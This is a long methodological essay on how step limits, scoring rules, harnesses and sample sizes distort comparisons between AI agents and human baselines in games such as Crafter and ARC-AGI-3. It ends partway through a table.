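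Those percentages are based on SmartPlay's score, not on the number of achievements. At every step, SmartPlay adds the number of achievements the player has unlocked so far to the score, so the total depends heavily on how long the player survives. A player who unlocked ten achievements in the first 100 steps and then hid safely until step 10,000 would score about 99,000 points, or 37 times the human average.

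By the same arithmetic, the human games must have been short, since a player with ten achievements would collect 2,680 points in only 268 steps. The players either died early or stopped long before the limit. The human baseline may therefore reflect how long three people kept playing more than how well they could play.

*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) uses a measure that is easier to interpret, the average share of the 22 achievements that each model unlocked. GPT-4o had the best result with text alone, at 33.1%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 37.3% when it also received an image. The paper's Crafter results don't include a human baseline, and Hafner's human Crafter score of 50.5% is on a different scale. The human experts unlocked 63% of the achievements on average. GPT-4o's text-only result is 52% of that figure, but dividing it by the human Crafter score would give 66%.

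The shortest games are in Synth Laboratories' *craftaxlm*, a software package for testing language models on a copy of Crafter. Each model played ten games of at most 30 calls, or roughly 150 steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 18.0% and GPT-4o 7.0%. Synth Laboratories describes the evaluation as limited in the package's documentation.

The same documentation also describes a second procedure, with five games of up to 300 actions and a modified formula:

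modified score = sum of ln(1 + pᵢ) / (22 × ln 2)

Here pᵢ is the success rate as a fraction between 0 and 1. This formula penalizes a player much less for never unlocking an achievement. A player who always unlocks every achievement except one, which they never unlock, gets 95.5% instead of 80.9%, and Hafner's experts get 68% instead of 52%. Anyone who adds a human row to such results therefore has to check which formula produced them.

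The most recent Crafter test is in *Better, Faster, Stronger*, the 2026 paper that also tested agents on a text-based navigation game. It compared several ways for the small model GPT-5.4-mini to learn from 200 practice games. The final test used 30 new maps in each of three runs. With every method, the model finished with less than 30% of the achievements.

That is lower than GPT-4o's 33.1% from two years earlier, but the two tests used different harnesses and models of different sizes, so the lower score doesn't show that models got worse. The 2026 paper left out flagship models because they cost too much, which makes its results weak evidence about the strongest models available that year.

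### Which comparisons hold up

The human data best show what people can do. Players unlocked all 22 achievements in each of five games, so practised players can complete the whole list.

For typical play, the number of achievements per game is the safest measure, because a small number of games doesn't bias it and a short limit can only lower it. The experts averaged 13.9. SPRING's return of 12.3 means it averaged between 12.3 and 13.2, so the difference is at most 1.6 achievements. With only five experts and five SPRING trials, that is too small to show that the experts were better on this measure. The 23-point gap in the Crafter score may exaggerate the experts' advantage, because the small number of trials may account for about ten points and the missing stone for several more.

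In BALROG, GPT-4o unlocked 7.3 achievements per game, about half as many as the experts, with a standard error of only half an achievement. A lack of steps is unlikely to explain this gap, since SPRING unlocked at least 12 in no more than 500 steps. Paglieri and colleagues' data therefore support the claim that GPT-4o, with their simple prompt, played well below the level of practised people. The data don't show that this was the best the model could do, because the older GPT-4 did far better with SPRING's nine questions and the information from Hafner's paper.

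The below-30% results for GPT-5.4-mini support a similar statement about that model. It had 2,000 actions per game, four times as many as in SPRING's longest games, and still unlocked fewer than seven achievements on average.

After five million steps of training, DLLM's average return was higher than the one published for the human experts. That isn't enough to show that it plays Crafter better than people, because its score was 12 points lower than the experts' and the human return comes from only five players.

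The craftaxlm results can rank models that played under the same 150-step limit, but they can't show how far those models were from human level. Setting 18.0% beside 50.5% compares ten very short games with human games of unknown length. The right comparison would be the experts' score after 150 steps, which somebody could calculate from the recorded games Hafner released.

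## Instructions, practice, memory and tools

Two experiments can agree on step limits, budgets and episode counts and still differ in their settings, and each difference can favor either side.

| Setting | Version that favors people | Version that favors agents |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Pictures | Text that already names the objects |
| Instructions | Brief hints that rely on everyday experience | A long manual that a model can reread before every action |
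| Practice | Hours of play that don't count | Training on similar games |
| Retries | Restarting a level after finding the solution | Rerunning poor results and keeping the better score |
| Starting state | A new map every time | The same map every time, so a memorised sequence works |
| Timing | Real time, if the model is slow | A game that pauses while the model thinks |
| Memory | A harness that discards the agent's earlier reasoning | A complete record of every move |
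| Tools | Pen and paper for people only | A code interpreter for agents only |

In many comparisons, both sides have advantages. Crafter's experts practised for hours, while SPRING had information from the paper that introduced the game. Both advantages probably raised scores, but we can't assume that they cancel out, because nobody measured either one. They may be large, because on Atari, changing a few settings affected Rainbow's median score more than the step limit did.

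### The games and players of ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games launched in March 2026, is an unusually careful attempt to give people and models the same settings. The ARC Prize Foundation built it to test whether AI systems can learn unfamiliar games as efficiently as people, and describes the design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Most of its 135 games are in private sets that model developers can't study. Players see a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and get no explanation of the rules or the goal. They have up to seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo and a click on a cell.

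The foundation recruited members of the public in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions. It paid them a fixed fee of $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they solved. Each person had one attempt per game. Staff asked players to finish after 20 minutes and stopped them after 30. About ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level.

According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people and models received the same information, a short prompt and a list of the available actions, and neither learned who was running the test. Only a player's first run counts, because ARC Prize wants to measure learning rather than memorisation.

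Some differences remained. People saw a colored picture, while models usually received the grid as numbers. People had a time limit but no limit on moves, while models had a limit on actions but none on how long they could think before each one.

People could also restart the current level at any time. Some did so after finding a solution, to complete the level in fewer actions. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper doesn't state whether the actions before the restart still counted. If they didn't, the human figure for those levels leaves out the exploration that the test is supposed to measure.

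### The fivefold cap and the squared score

The score compares the number of actions that the agent needs for a level, a, with a human baseline, h:

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 115%

An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the reason for squaring: without it, an agent that wasted half its moves would still get half the credit. (The formula printed in the paper would allow 132%, but its text and ARC Prize's scoring documentation both put the maximum at 115%.)

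A game's score is then the weighted average of its level scores, with level 2 counting twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. The score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. In a six-level game the weights add up to 21, so an agent that completes only the first three levels scores at most 6/21, or 29%.

To save money, the foundation stops an agent once it has taken five times as many actions as the human baseline on a level. According to the paper, this has a negligible effect on scores, because an agent that needs more actions than that would earn less than 4% for the level.

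That reasoning covers only the level on which the agent was stopped. Players have to complete the levels in order, so the agent also loses its chance at the later ones. Suppose an agent matches the baseline on every level of a six-level game except the second, where it needs six times as many actions. It would score 91% without the cap, but with the cap it stops on level 2 and scores 5%. The loss is negligible for agents that would have failed the later levels too, which probably describes most models at launch, when all scored below 1%. It could be large for an agent that explores slowly and then plays well.

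### From the second-best player to the median

At launch, the baseline for each level was the second-best of about ten first-time players. In April 2026, ARC Prize replaced this with the median player. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice blindly, and the wrong choice could rule out the shortest solution, so a baseline set by one very efficient run partly reflected luck.

The foundation also raised the maximum score for each level from 100% to 115%. Under the old maximum, a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still scored below 100% overall, because the other levels couldn't make up for the low score.

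ARC Prize estimates the combined effect at about half a percentage point for both people and AI. The effect on a stronger agent could be much larger. If five people complete a level in 30, 40, 60, 80 and 120 actions, the second-best count is 40 and the median is 60.

| Agent's actions | Score against the second-best player | Score against the median player |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.4% | 1% |
| 60 | 44% | 100% |

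The weak agent gains about half a point, and the strong agent gains 56 points. ARC Prize's figure for people is equally small, which suggests that the second-best and median players were usually closer together than in this example. Still, the change may matter a good deal once models approach the baseline, though it hardly matters when every model scores below 1%.

### A median of those who finished

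The median covers only the players who completed the level. ARC Prize uses the upper median, which is the third-fastest of four or five finishers, or the slower of two. In the public game sp80, two of twelve people completed the last level, so the baseline for that level is the slower of those two.

This makes the baseline stricter than the word "median" suggests, just as METR's use of successful attempts made hard tasks look shorter. A median for all twelve players would probably be higher, so agents would score better against it.

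ARC Prize's table of results for the 25 public games shows how many people the baseline leaves out. Participants completed the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. The table also gives the number of levels completed by each game's ten best players. Under the rule that limits a game's score to the levels completed, and with generous assumptions about the remaining players, the average participant could have scored at most about 64%, however few actions they used. The real average must be lower, because many people who finished a level took more actions than the baseline.

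A forum commenter, momom2, roughly estimated 40% to 80% from the published graphs. The commenter called the claim that people can solve 100% of the games "basically p-hacking", meaning that the foundation had chosen its rules to get the result. That is too harsh, because the foundation openly states that the claim means only that at least two people completed each game. But the criticism is fair when readers take 100% as a typical person's score. A score of 100% describes a hypothetical player who completes every level of every game as efficiently as the median finisher.

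### What the harness let the model remember

A person who plays one of these games remembers what they were thinking a moment ago. Whether a model does depends on its harness.

In July 2026 OpenAI argued that the official ARC-AGI-3 harness had held back its model GPT-5.6 Sol. It complained that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026). The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

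OpenAI reran the public games with two settings from its standard API. One kept the model's reasoning from turn to turn, and the other condensed old history instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model wrote a sixth as many tokens. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes one game in which no leading model had passed the first level with the official harness. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with the new settings.

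Coin House shows why forgetting is so costly when a test counts actions. Suppose that every room opens onto every other and a player has to look into all 20. A player who remembers which rooms she has seen needs 20 visits. A player who forgets, and picks one of the 20 at random each time, needs about 72 on average:

20 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20) ≈ 72

Someone who took 72 visits against a baseline of 20 would score 8% under the squared formula, even if they recognised every coin and opened every chest correctly.

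### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, with two harnesses in September 2026. The standard harness gives every company's models the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The provider's harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the hidden reasoning and condense long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists the scores on 55 private games at six levels of reasoning effort:

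| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are each the best of six. Choosing the best score hardly affects the provider's figure, since every score in that column is above 96%. Scores with the standard harness vary by 45 points depending on the reasoning effort. This is probably because a model that loses its reasoning has to redo much of it before every move, so it matters how much thinking it can do each time.

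The run with the better score also cost less, about $18,800 compared with $26,100. It still cost around $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human participants about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

With the provider's harness and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The score barely reflects this margin because it is capped at 115%, which an agent reaches by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline.

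Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the 7.8% came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness. This is still a large improvement over 7.8%, but 37 points of the reported gap came from the change of harness.

A newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since reached 100% with a provider's harness, as Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports.

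### Code tools and second tries

ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets the model write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and a model of the guards' patrols. ARC Prize doesn't treat such runs as comparable with its human study, because the participants had no code interpreter or scratch pad. It attributes the results to the model and its tools together.

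This is a sensible reason, but applied strictly, it would also rule out the standard harness, which lets Astra carry notes forward. Those notes are a kind of scratch pad, which the human players didn't have. The players needed one less, because they could remember their own reasoning.

Agents that write code can use fewer actions than the human baseline on the levels they complete. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes an agent that writes search programs in Python and then carries out many moves at once. In one run on the public games, it completed 143 of 183 levels, using a median of 0.77 times as many actions as the human baseline on those levels. This ratio excludes the 40 levels it failed, much as the human baseline excludes people who failed. The agent's overall score, which includes the failed levels, was 59.4%.

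The same paper argues that the main obstacle for models is perceiving the grid, not planning. The ARC Prize Foundation disagrees. In its early tests, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one game without a harness and 97.1% with one built by researchers at Duke University. The foundation takes this as evidence that models can perceive the grid well enough. But the Duke harness let the model analyse its past observations with code. The result shows that the numbers in those observations contain the necessary information, but not whether a model without code can read them as easily as a person sees a picture.

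Some agents also had the advantage of second tries. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a harness in which models write each game's rules as a program. Whenever a game's score was below 80, the researchers ran that game again with another model or setting and kept the higher score. This is a limited form of best-of-n, while the human players had a single attempt.

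### CogArena and its borrowed participants

The ARC Prize Foundation was able to test people on the same games. *CogArena* takes most of its human figures from earlier psychology experiments, and no people have completed its new versions of the tasks.

CogArena converts each accuracy measure into a score from 0 to 1, using the mean and standard deviation of the original participants. An agent scores 0.5 if it matches their average and 0.84 if it is one standard deviation better. Four inexpensive models averaged 0.345, compared with 0.159 for an agent that pressed keys at random.

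The researchers decline to say whether the models performed worse than people. The original participants did different versions of the experiments, so a model's low score might reflect the new implementation.

The harness could also cause a failure. In one experiment, the participant watches moving dots and judges their direction. People answer faster when more of the dots move together, but none of the 21 agent sessions that could be tested showed this pattern. The researchers say a likely cause is that the harness passed the model single screenshots, which can't show motion.

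The settings could also help the models, for example by providing screenshots. When the researchers removed the screenshots in four tasks and left only the page's text and a list of its buttons, the combined scores fell by 31% to 53%.

The researchers are more confident about the direction of an effect than its size. A change in the display might easily shift an agent's accuracy by ten points, but it is less likely to reverse a pattern such as cooperating more often after the other player has cooperated. CogArena's third level tests only for such patterns, so it depends less on whether the old and new experiments match exactly. The moving dots are an exception because the setting removed the information altogether.

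### Identical conditions or fair ones

Some researchers want people and machines to face identical conditions. In The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI tests, argues that a truly general AI shouldn't need special help because ordinary people can solve the games without instructions or tools.

Strict conditions also prevent an experimenter from supplying the skill the test is meant to measure. The foundation had researchers build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested those harnesses on the others. The Duke harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game, but the model still scored 0% on another. Some of the skill in the successful run may therefore have come from the people who designed the harness.

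Others think that each kind of player should get conditions that let it show what it can do. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) bases this view on studies of infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats in the air than at one resting on a surface. They seem to expect things to fall, but their poor motor control hides this expectation.

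Better conditions can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English words, so researchers taught sign language to one of them instead. He learned some signs but never the grammar, which is much stronger evidence of a real limit than his failure to speak.

Firestone recommends three ways to make a comparison fairer. Researchers can give machines human limits, for example by passing images through a model of the eye before a vision program processes them. They can also give people the machine's limits, as in a study where people saw meaningless patterns that a vision program had labelled as familiar objects. When people had to choose from the program's list of labels, they picked the same label as the program more often than chance would predict. Finally, researchers can adapt the task to each kind of subject, as when psychologists reward children with stickers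 and adults with money.

The 62.7% is a weak comparison with humans because the human participants played under easier conditions. A model in the standard harness is like a relay team in which a new person makes each move, with only the list of past moves and the notes left by earlier players. Such a team would surely need more actions than one person who remembers the whole game. The harness is still a good way to rank models because it treats them all alike.

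Firestone's approach favors the 99.9% figure, but it needs a rule for which aids to allow, since PRO-LONG's code tools also let Astra show more of its ability. One reasonable rule is to allow only aids that restore something the human players had. The provider's harness restores memory between moves and contains no knowledge of the games, whereas a code interpreter adds exact, automatic search, which the players lacked. By this rule, the provider's harness gives the fairest of the three comparisons with people.

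Chollet has moved in this direction. After OpenAI's July results, he told The Decoder that general settings were acceptable if every customer could use them and nobody had developed them for ARC-AGI-3. He conceded that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue" and asked companies to report both the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes scores from both harnesses.

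The same standard should apply to the human players, whose test conditions probably made them look worse. The foundation paid them for each game they solved, not for using few actions. They had 90 minutes for about nine games, and trying a key was often quicker than thinking about it. Astra could think at length before each move without lowering its score. Human haste may therefore explain some of the 51.7% difference in actions.

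People may also have given up early. The median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, far short of the 20 minutes allowed, so few attempts failed because time ran out. More people might have finished if they had been given more reason to persist.

The choice of harness matters less when comparing Astra with an average participant. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for judging machines against an inflated idea of human ability, and readers could easily make this mistake by treating the 100% mark as average human performance. The average participant could have scored at most 64% on the public games, and probably scored well below that. Astra scored 62.7% on the private games, which are harder for people too. Even with the standard harness, it probably did better than most participants.

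## Repairing the comparison: new runs and re-scored old ones

Researchers can repair a mismatched comparison by running the agent under the human study's limits, running people under the agent's limits, re-scoring recorded human games, or scoring both sides at several limits.

### Running the agent under the human limits

The most direct repair is to keep the human score and rerun the agent with the human study's step limit, starting conditions and scoring rule. The experimenter also tells the agent whatever the people knew about the limit. At $5 per 1,000 steps, twenty Crafter games of up to 10,000 steps each would cost at most $1,000 per agent.

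Testing an agent with a longer step limit takes less compute if the agent didn't know its old limit and the harness saved its state. The experimenter can then resume only the episodes that the old limit cut off, because a longer limit wouldn't have changed the others. The extra steps may also make little difference. *DeskCraft* (2026), a test on professional desktop software, gave the model Kimi-K2.6 a limit of 300 steps per task instead of the usual 100. The model completed 13 more tasks between steps 100 and 200, and none after that.

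This repair fails if the human study doesn't state its limits, or states them only in hours. It also doesn't reduce any noise in the human score, and can't reproduce the practice people had beforehand.

### Running people under the agent's limits

In the second repair, new participants take the agent's test with the same step limit, interface, instructions, random seeds and scoring rule. The main cost is paying them. *VeriWeb* paid $20 for each 12-minute attempt at a web search. At that rate, a hundred attempts would cost $2,000.

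VeriWeb is also the clearest case of new human runs changing an older figure. The human success rate was assumed to be nearly 100%, but it was zero in the new runs, which had a 12-minute limit. The people who wrote the reference answers had taken one to two hours per session. The best agent completed 10.3% of the full set, so the agents went from far behind people to slightly ahead.

A rerun can also change the human score because it covers different tasks. For the grid puzzles of ARC, the forerunner of ARC-AGI-3, *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (2023) cites an earlier human result of 80% on a subset of the puzzles. *H-ARC* (2024) tested 1,729 online workers with three attempts per puzzle. They solved 76.2% of the training set and 64.2% of the harder evaluation set. The 12-point difference between the two sets is larger than the 3.8-point difference between the earlier result and the new training-set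 result.

No one seems to have published a rerun of older games such as Crafter and Atari with people playing under a language-model agent's step limit. Most of the recent agent studies that test their own participants introduce new tasks, so they have no older human score to correct. They show how hard it is to match all the test conditions for people and agents at once.

GameWorld gave its two human players the same 100 actions per task as the agents, but Han and colleagues note that both players were computer science graduate students. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.

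In Learn2Play Bench, people and agents played the same games through the same interface. The agents could write programs, but Li and colleagues barred the human participants from using code or AI tools. In a game that required working out a hidden formula, Claude Opus 5 used a program to search for the coefficients and got a perfect score.

By contrast, *AppSci-Bench* let its participants use Claude Code with Opus 4.8, the same model the agent used. Its human baseline therefore measures people working with the model. The paper also compares each human attempt with the average of three successful agent builds, which leaves out the agent's failures.

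New human runs can even create a mismatch. In *Can Language Models Play the Wikipedia Game?* (2026), players try to reach a target article by following links. The models had 100 steps per game. Nine people played 109 games, each limited to ten minutes so that the researchers could collect more games. A person would have to click every six seconds to use 100 steps in that time, so the human success rate probably understates what these people could do in 100 steps.

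Researchers also have to use the same statistic for agents and humans. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) recruited 517 people and collected 20 attempts at each problem. Its "human" score is the 80th percentile of those attempts, because low scores often reflected a lack of effort. This is a sensible way to represent an engaged person, but if scores are normally distributed, the 80th percentile is 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, so an agent as good as the average participant would appear worse than humans.

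### Re-scoring recorded human games

If the human study recorded each action, researchers can apply the agent's procedure to the old games without recruiting anyone:

1. Cut each human game at the agent's step limit and score what the player had achieved by then.
2. Draw as many games at random as the agent had episodes. If people played several games each, draw the people first.
3. Calculate the statistic that the paper reports for the agent.
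4. Repeat the draw thousands of times, then report the average and the range that contains 95% of the results.

Suppose an agent plays two 50-step episodes of Coin House, and a paper reports its better score, 5 coins, beside Mira's best of 10 coins from five 100-step episodes. Mira had 3, 3, 4, 4 and 6 coins after 50 steps of her five games. Among the ten possible pairs of these games, the better 50-step score is 6 coins in four pairs, 4 in five and 3 in one, for an average of 4.7. The agent seemed half as good as Mira, but the two are about level when her games are scored using the agent's step limit and episode count.

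*Probing the Multi-turn Planning Capabilities of LLMs via 20 Question Games* (2023) did something similar to the second step when it randomly divided recorded human games into separate runs to estimate the mean and spread.

Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, applied the first step to Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine elements such as fire and water to discover new ones. They had records from 29,493 people and gave each language model 500 trials. People discovered an average of 51 elements over all their trials, but only 42 within the first 500. GPT-4o discovered 35, which is 69% of the first average and 83% of the second. OpenAI's o1 discovered 177.

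The overall average dropped by nine elements, entirely because of the roughly 10% of people who made 500 trials or more. They must have discovered about 90 elements each after the cut to account for that drop.

Even with the long games cut, the comparison still favors the models, because the average person stopped after only 159 trials. Keeping only the people who reached 500 trials would equalize the length, but would probably select the most enthusiastic players. Comparing people and models after 100 trials, when more people were still playing, would reduce this bias.

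Few data sets allow the full procedure. Crafter's recorded games and the human playthroughs of *ARC-AGI-3* do, because they preserve the sequence of actions. *VeriWeb* has action logs for 302 human demonstrations, averaging 272.5 steps, but its reviewers kept only those that met all their criteria, and nobody can calculate a success rate without the failures.

Re-scoring also can't fix a difference between the tasks. *CogArena* tests visual recognition with images that are probably easier than the photographs in the original human study, and re-scoring the old data can't show how those participants would have done with the new images.

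### When players know the limit

A more basic weakness of re-scoring is that people play differently when they know their time is short. A Crafter player who expects 10,000 steps may spend the first 500 building a shelter and planting saplings. With only 500 steps, the same player might go straight for quick achievements. Scoring the longer game at step 500 would then understate what the player could do under the short limit and make the agent look better by comparison.

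Cutting long runs short can also overstate an agent's score under a shorter limit. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks, tested Claude Opus 5.5 on aircraft design with a stated limit of either four or eight hours. Opus scored 14.3 points higher with the eight-hour limit, even though 38 of its 48 runs under that limit finished within four hours. With the four-hour limit, it often stopped after about an hour, and no run in either condition reached its limit. Cutting the eight-hour runs at four hours would therefore probably overstate Opus's score under a four-hour limit.

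Another model, GLM-5.3, worked just as long and scored the same whether its stated limit was eight or sixteen hours. There is no general correction for the effect of a stated limit, and people may vary as much as models do in how they respond to one.

One way to avoid the problem is not to tell agents how long a run will last, as in *EviCraft* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a Minecraft benchmark published in November. The score one hour into a two-hour run is then a valid one-hour score. DeepSeek v4.1 Flash averaged 139.6 points after one hour of game time and 147.0 after two.

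This is harder with people, who can guess the length from how long their appointment is or how much they are paid. A cheaper check is to give a small group the short limit and compare their scores with those from everyone else's longer games, cut off at the same limit.

### Scoring both sides at several limits

The fourth repair replaces the single score with a curve of score against step limit, one for agents and one for humans. One set of long runs can provide the whole curve if the players didn't know the limit. *SceneActBench* (2026), which tests agents on 3D scenes, re-scored saved stages of its runs at limits from 10 to 150 steps. Overall scores rose by 12.0 to 27.7 points between the lowest and highest limits, and the agents' ranking changed.

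The limits can also be multiples of the human step count. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) reports what share of an agent's successes took no more than one, two or three times as many steps as a person. This is a strict standard, because the human step counts come from cleaned-up recordings rather than people's first tries.

Rainbow's scores at several time limits came from the same training runs, but players who plan around a stated limit need new runs at each limit. *OWE-Bench* ran six models separately at limits from 1/128 to 1/2 of the full time. Running a model once at each halving from 1/2 down to 1/128 takes less time in total than one more full-length run.

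GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points at every limit up to an eighth of the full time. The two were level at a quarter of the full time, and Fable led by 10 points at the full limit. An experimenter who tested only one limit could therefore have reported either model as the better engineer.

A curve of human scores across step limits is harder to get. We can't derive one from an old average, and testing people separately at each limit requires new players, because anyone who has already played knows the game.

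### How many episodes to plan for

Before paying for new runs, researchers can calculate how many they need. For two success rates near p that differ by d, the number of independent episodes on each side is about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so a study of two equally good players would report a difference one time in twenty. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so four out of five such studies would detect a real difference of size d. At p = 0.5, detecting a 10-point difference takes 392 episodes on each side, and detecting a 20-point difference takes 98.

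The human episodes must also be independent for 392 games to be enough. If each person plays five games and the intraclass correlation is 0.2, the design effect is 1.8, so about 706 human games are needed.

Extra agent episodes can replace only some of the human ones. With unequal numbers, the requirement is:

1/n(human) + 1/n(agent) = d² / (7.84 × p(1 − p))

To detect a 10-point difference, 300 human games and about 565 agent episodes are enough. If there are 196 human games or fewer, no number of agent episodes is enough.

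Yi and colleagues had 30 people play one stage of EviCraft, in which the player has to find diamonds and make a pickaxe. The volunteers had the same start, supplies, instructions and tools as the agent, and the same limit of 15 minutes of game time. Twenty-two of the 30 succeeded, compared with 11 of 30 runs by DeepSeek v4.1 Flash.

By the formula, a study of this size can reliably detect only differences of about 36 points or more. The measured gap was 37 points, with a 95% interval from roughly 13 to 60. This is good evidence that people did better than the model, but a poor estimate of how much better. The volunteers may have benefited from seeing a 3D view while the model read lists of blocks, but they had no practice run and were not paid. Everyone also played in the same world, so the gap could be different in other worlds.

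### Testing both sides on the same worlds

Some worlds are harder than others, so having people and agents play in different ones adds noise to the gap between them. The main experiment in EviCraft shows how to remove this noise. It compares two versions of the game rather than people with agents, but the method is the same. In one version, the agent's tools use only information the agent could have seen, while in the other they can also locate ore buried out of sight.

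Each model played each version five times in each of ten worlds, always from the same saved start. Yi and colleagues averaged the five scores, subtracted one version's average from the other's within each world, and averaged the ten differences. For DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, access to hidden ore raised the score by an average of 37.2 points on a 300-point scale.

They calculated a 95% bootstrap interval of 30.8 to 44.2 points from 10,000 averages, each taken over ten worlds drawn at random from the original ten, with repeats allowed. Because ten worlds are few for this method, they added a sign-flip test. If the version made no difference, each world's gap would be as likely to be negative as positive. All ten gaps had the same sign, which happens in only two of the 1,024 possible patterns of signs, so p is 2/1,024, or 0.002. With five worlds, the lowest possible p is 2/32, or 0.06, so a study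 needs at least six worlds to reach the 5% level with this test.

To see how much pairing could help in a comparison with people, suppose that both sides succeed half the time and find the same worlds hard. The variance of a single result is then 0.25. Suppose also that 0.10 of this comes from differences between worlds and 0.15 from luck within a world, and that each side plays five games in each of ten worlds.

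| Worlds | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|
| Ten different worlds for each side | √(2 × (0.10 + 0.15/5) / 10) = 16 points |
| The same ten worlds for both | √(2 × (0.15/5) / 10) = 7.7 points |

Without shared worlds, each side would need about 43 worlds instead of ten to get the same precision.

If people and agents play the same worlds, with one game each per world, the required number of games is multiplied by 1 − r, where r is the correlation between their results. In this example r is 0.4, so the number of games needed to detect a 10-point difference falls from 392 to 235. If how hard a world is for people is unrelated to how hard it is for agents, r is zero and sharing worlds doesn't reduce the number of games. If r is negative, sharing worlds increases it.

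An agent can replay a world with no memory of it, but a person can't, so collecting five human games in one world takes five people. A shared seed guarantees only that players start from the same state. In a game with random events, two players' worlds may diverge as soon as they act differently.

### Spending a small budget

If recordings of the human episodes exist, re-scoring them comes first, since it takes only an analyst's time. The analyst can re-score the agent's logs at several step limits just as easily. If the agent is far ahead of the human baseline at every limit, or far behind at every limit, new runs may not be worth paying for.

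If there are no recordings but the human study states its limits, the next choice is to run the agent for longer. About twenty episodes are enough to show whether many are still censored at the human limit.

New human runs are usually the last repair to try because they cost the most and take the longest to organise. When nobody knows the original limits, they should come first, because no other repair can produce a matched comparison. The money is better spent on more people and more worlds than on more games per person. At VeriWeb's rate of $20 an attempt, $1,000 pays for 50 people to play one game each, five in each of ten worlds. With the variances in the example above, a sample of this size could detect a gap of about 22 points. Detecting a 10-point gap would take about 235 people and cost $4,700.

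## What can be claimed from mismatched figures, and how to state the caveat

Sometimes nobody can rerun the agent, test new people, re-score old recordings or measure both sides at several limits. Even then, a mismatched comparison can show which side is better if the mismatch favored the side that did worse.

### Leads that survive a different step limit

Suppose an agent averages 7 coins in Coin House with a limit of 50 steps, people average 6 coins with a limit of 100, and all other settings match. Players never lose coins, so with 50 more steps the agent would still have at least 7. People would have had at most 6 after 50 steps. The agent therefore leads at both limits:

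agent(100) ≥ agent(50) > people(100) ≥ people(50)

Apart from chance, its true lead at either limit is at least the one coin in the published figures.

If the agent averages 3 coins instead, the result doesn't show who plays better at either limit. After 50 steps people might have had 2 coins or 5, and after 100 steps the agent might have had 3 or 9.

When the agent has the longer limit, only a human lead is safe to claim. The Atari agent Wayfarer, for example, reached 88% of the human score in Montezuma's Revenge, although its episodes could probably last six times as long. Extra time can't explain its lower score, so on these figures Wayfarer was behind.

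A large enough lead can hold even when the mismatch favours the agent, but this requires an extra assumption about how the agent's points were spread over the episode. In Atlantis, a 2016 agent scored 31 times the human figure in up to 30 minutes. At a steady rate, it would have had over five times the human figure after five minutes. It would have been behind then only if it had scored less than about 3% of its points by that time.

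### Scores that can fall

When an agent and a person play for different numbers of days, the one with more money might not be ahead over the same number of days, whichever played longer. Balances can fall as well as rise. In Vending-Bench, the player runs a vending machine business and pays a fee of $2 a day. Suppose an agent has $900 on day 30 and a person has $844 on day 67. If the agent sells nothing more, the fee alone reduces its balance to $826 by day 67, which is less than the person has. If it keeps selling, it could be far ahead.

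The same problem arises when only the latest answer counts. In *Benchmarking LLM abilities on postdoc-level natural science problems* (2026), the agent has an hour per episode, and the software grades the submission present at the deadline. An agent that replaces a good submission with a worse one would have scored higher with less time.

Extra steps can lower some scores only slightly. In Crafter, the return can fall by at most 0.9, because achievements are permanent and Hafner capped health at nine points, each worth 0.1. An agent that outscored people by a full point under a shorter step limit than theirs would therefore still lead if it had as many steps as they did.

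| Effect of extra steps on the score | Examples | Agent had fewer steps | Agent had more steps |
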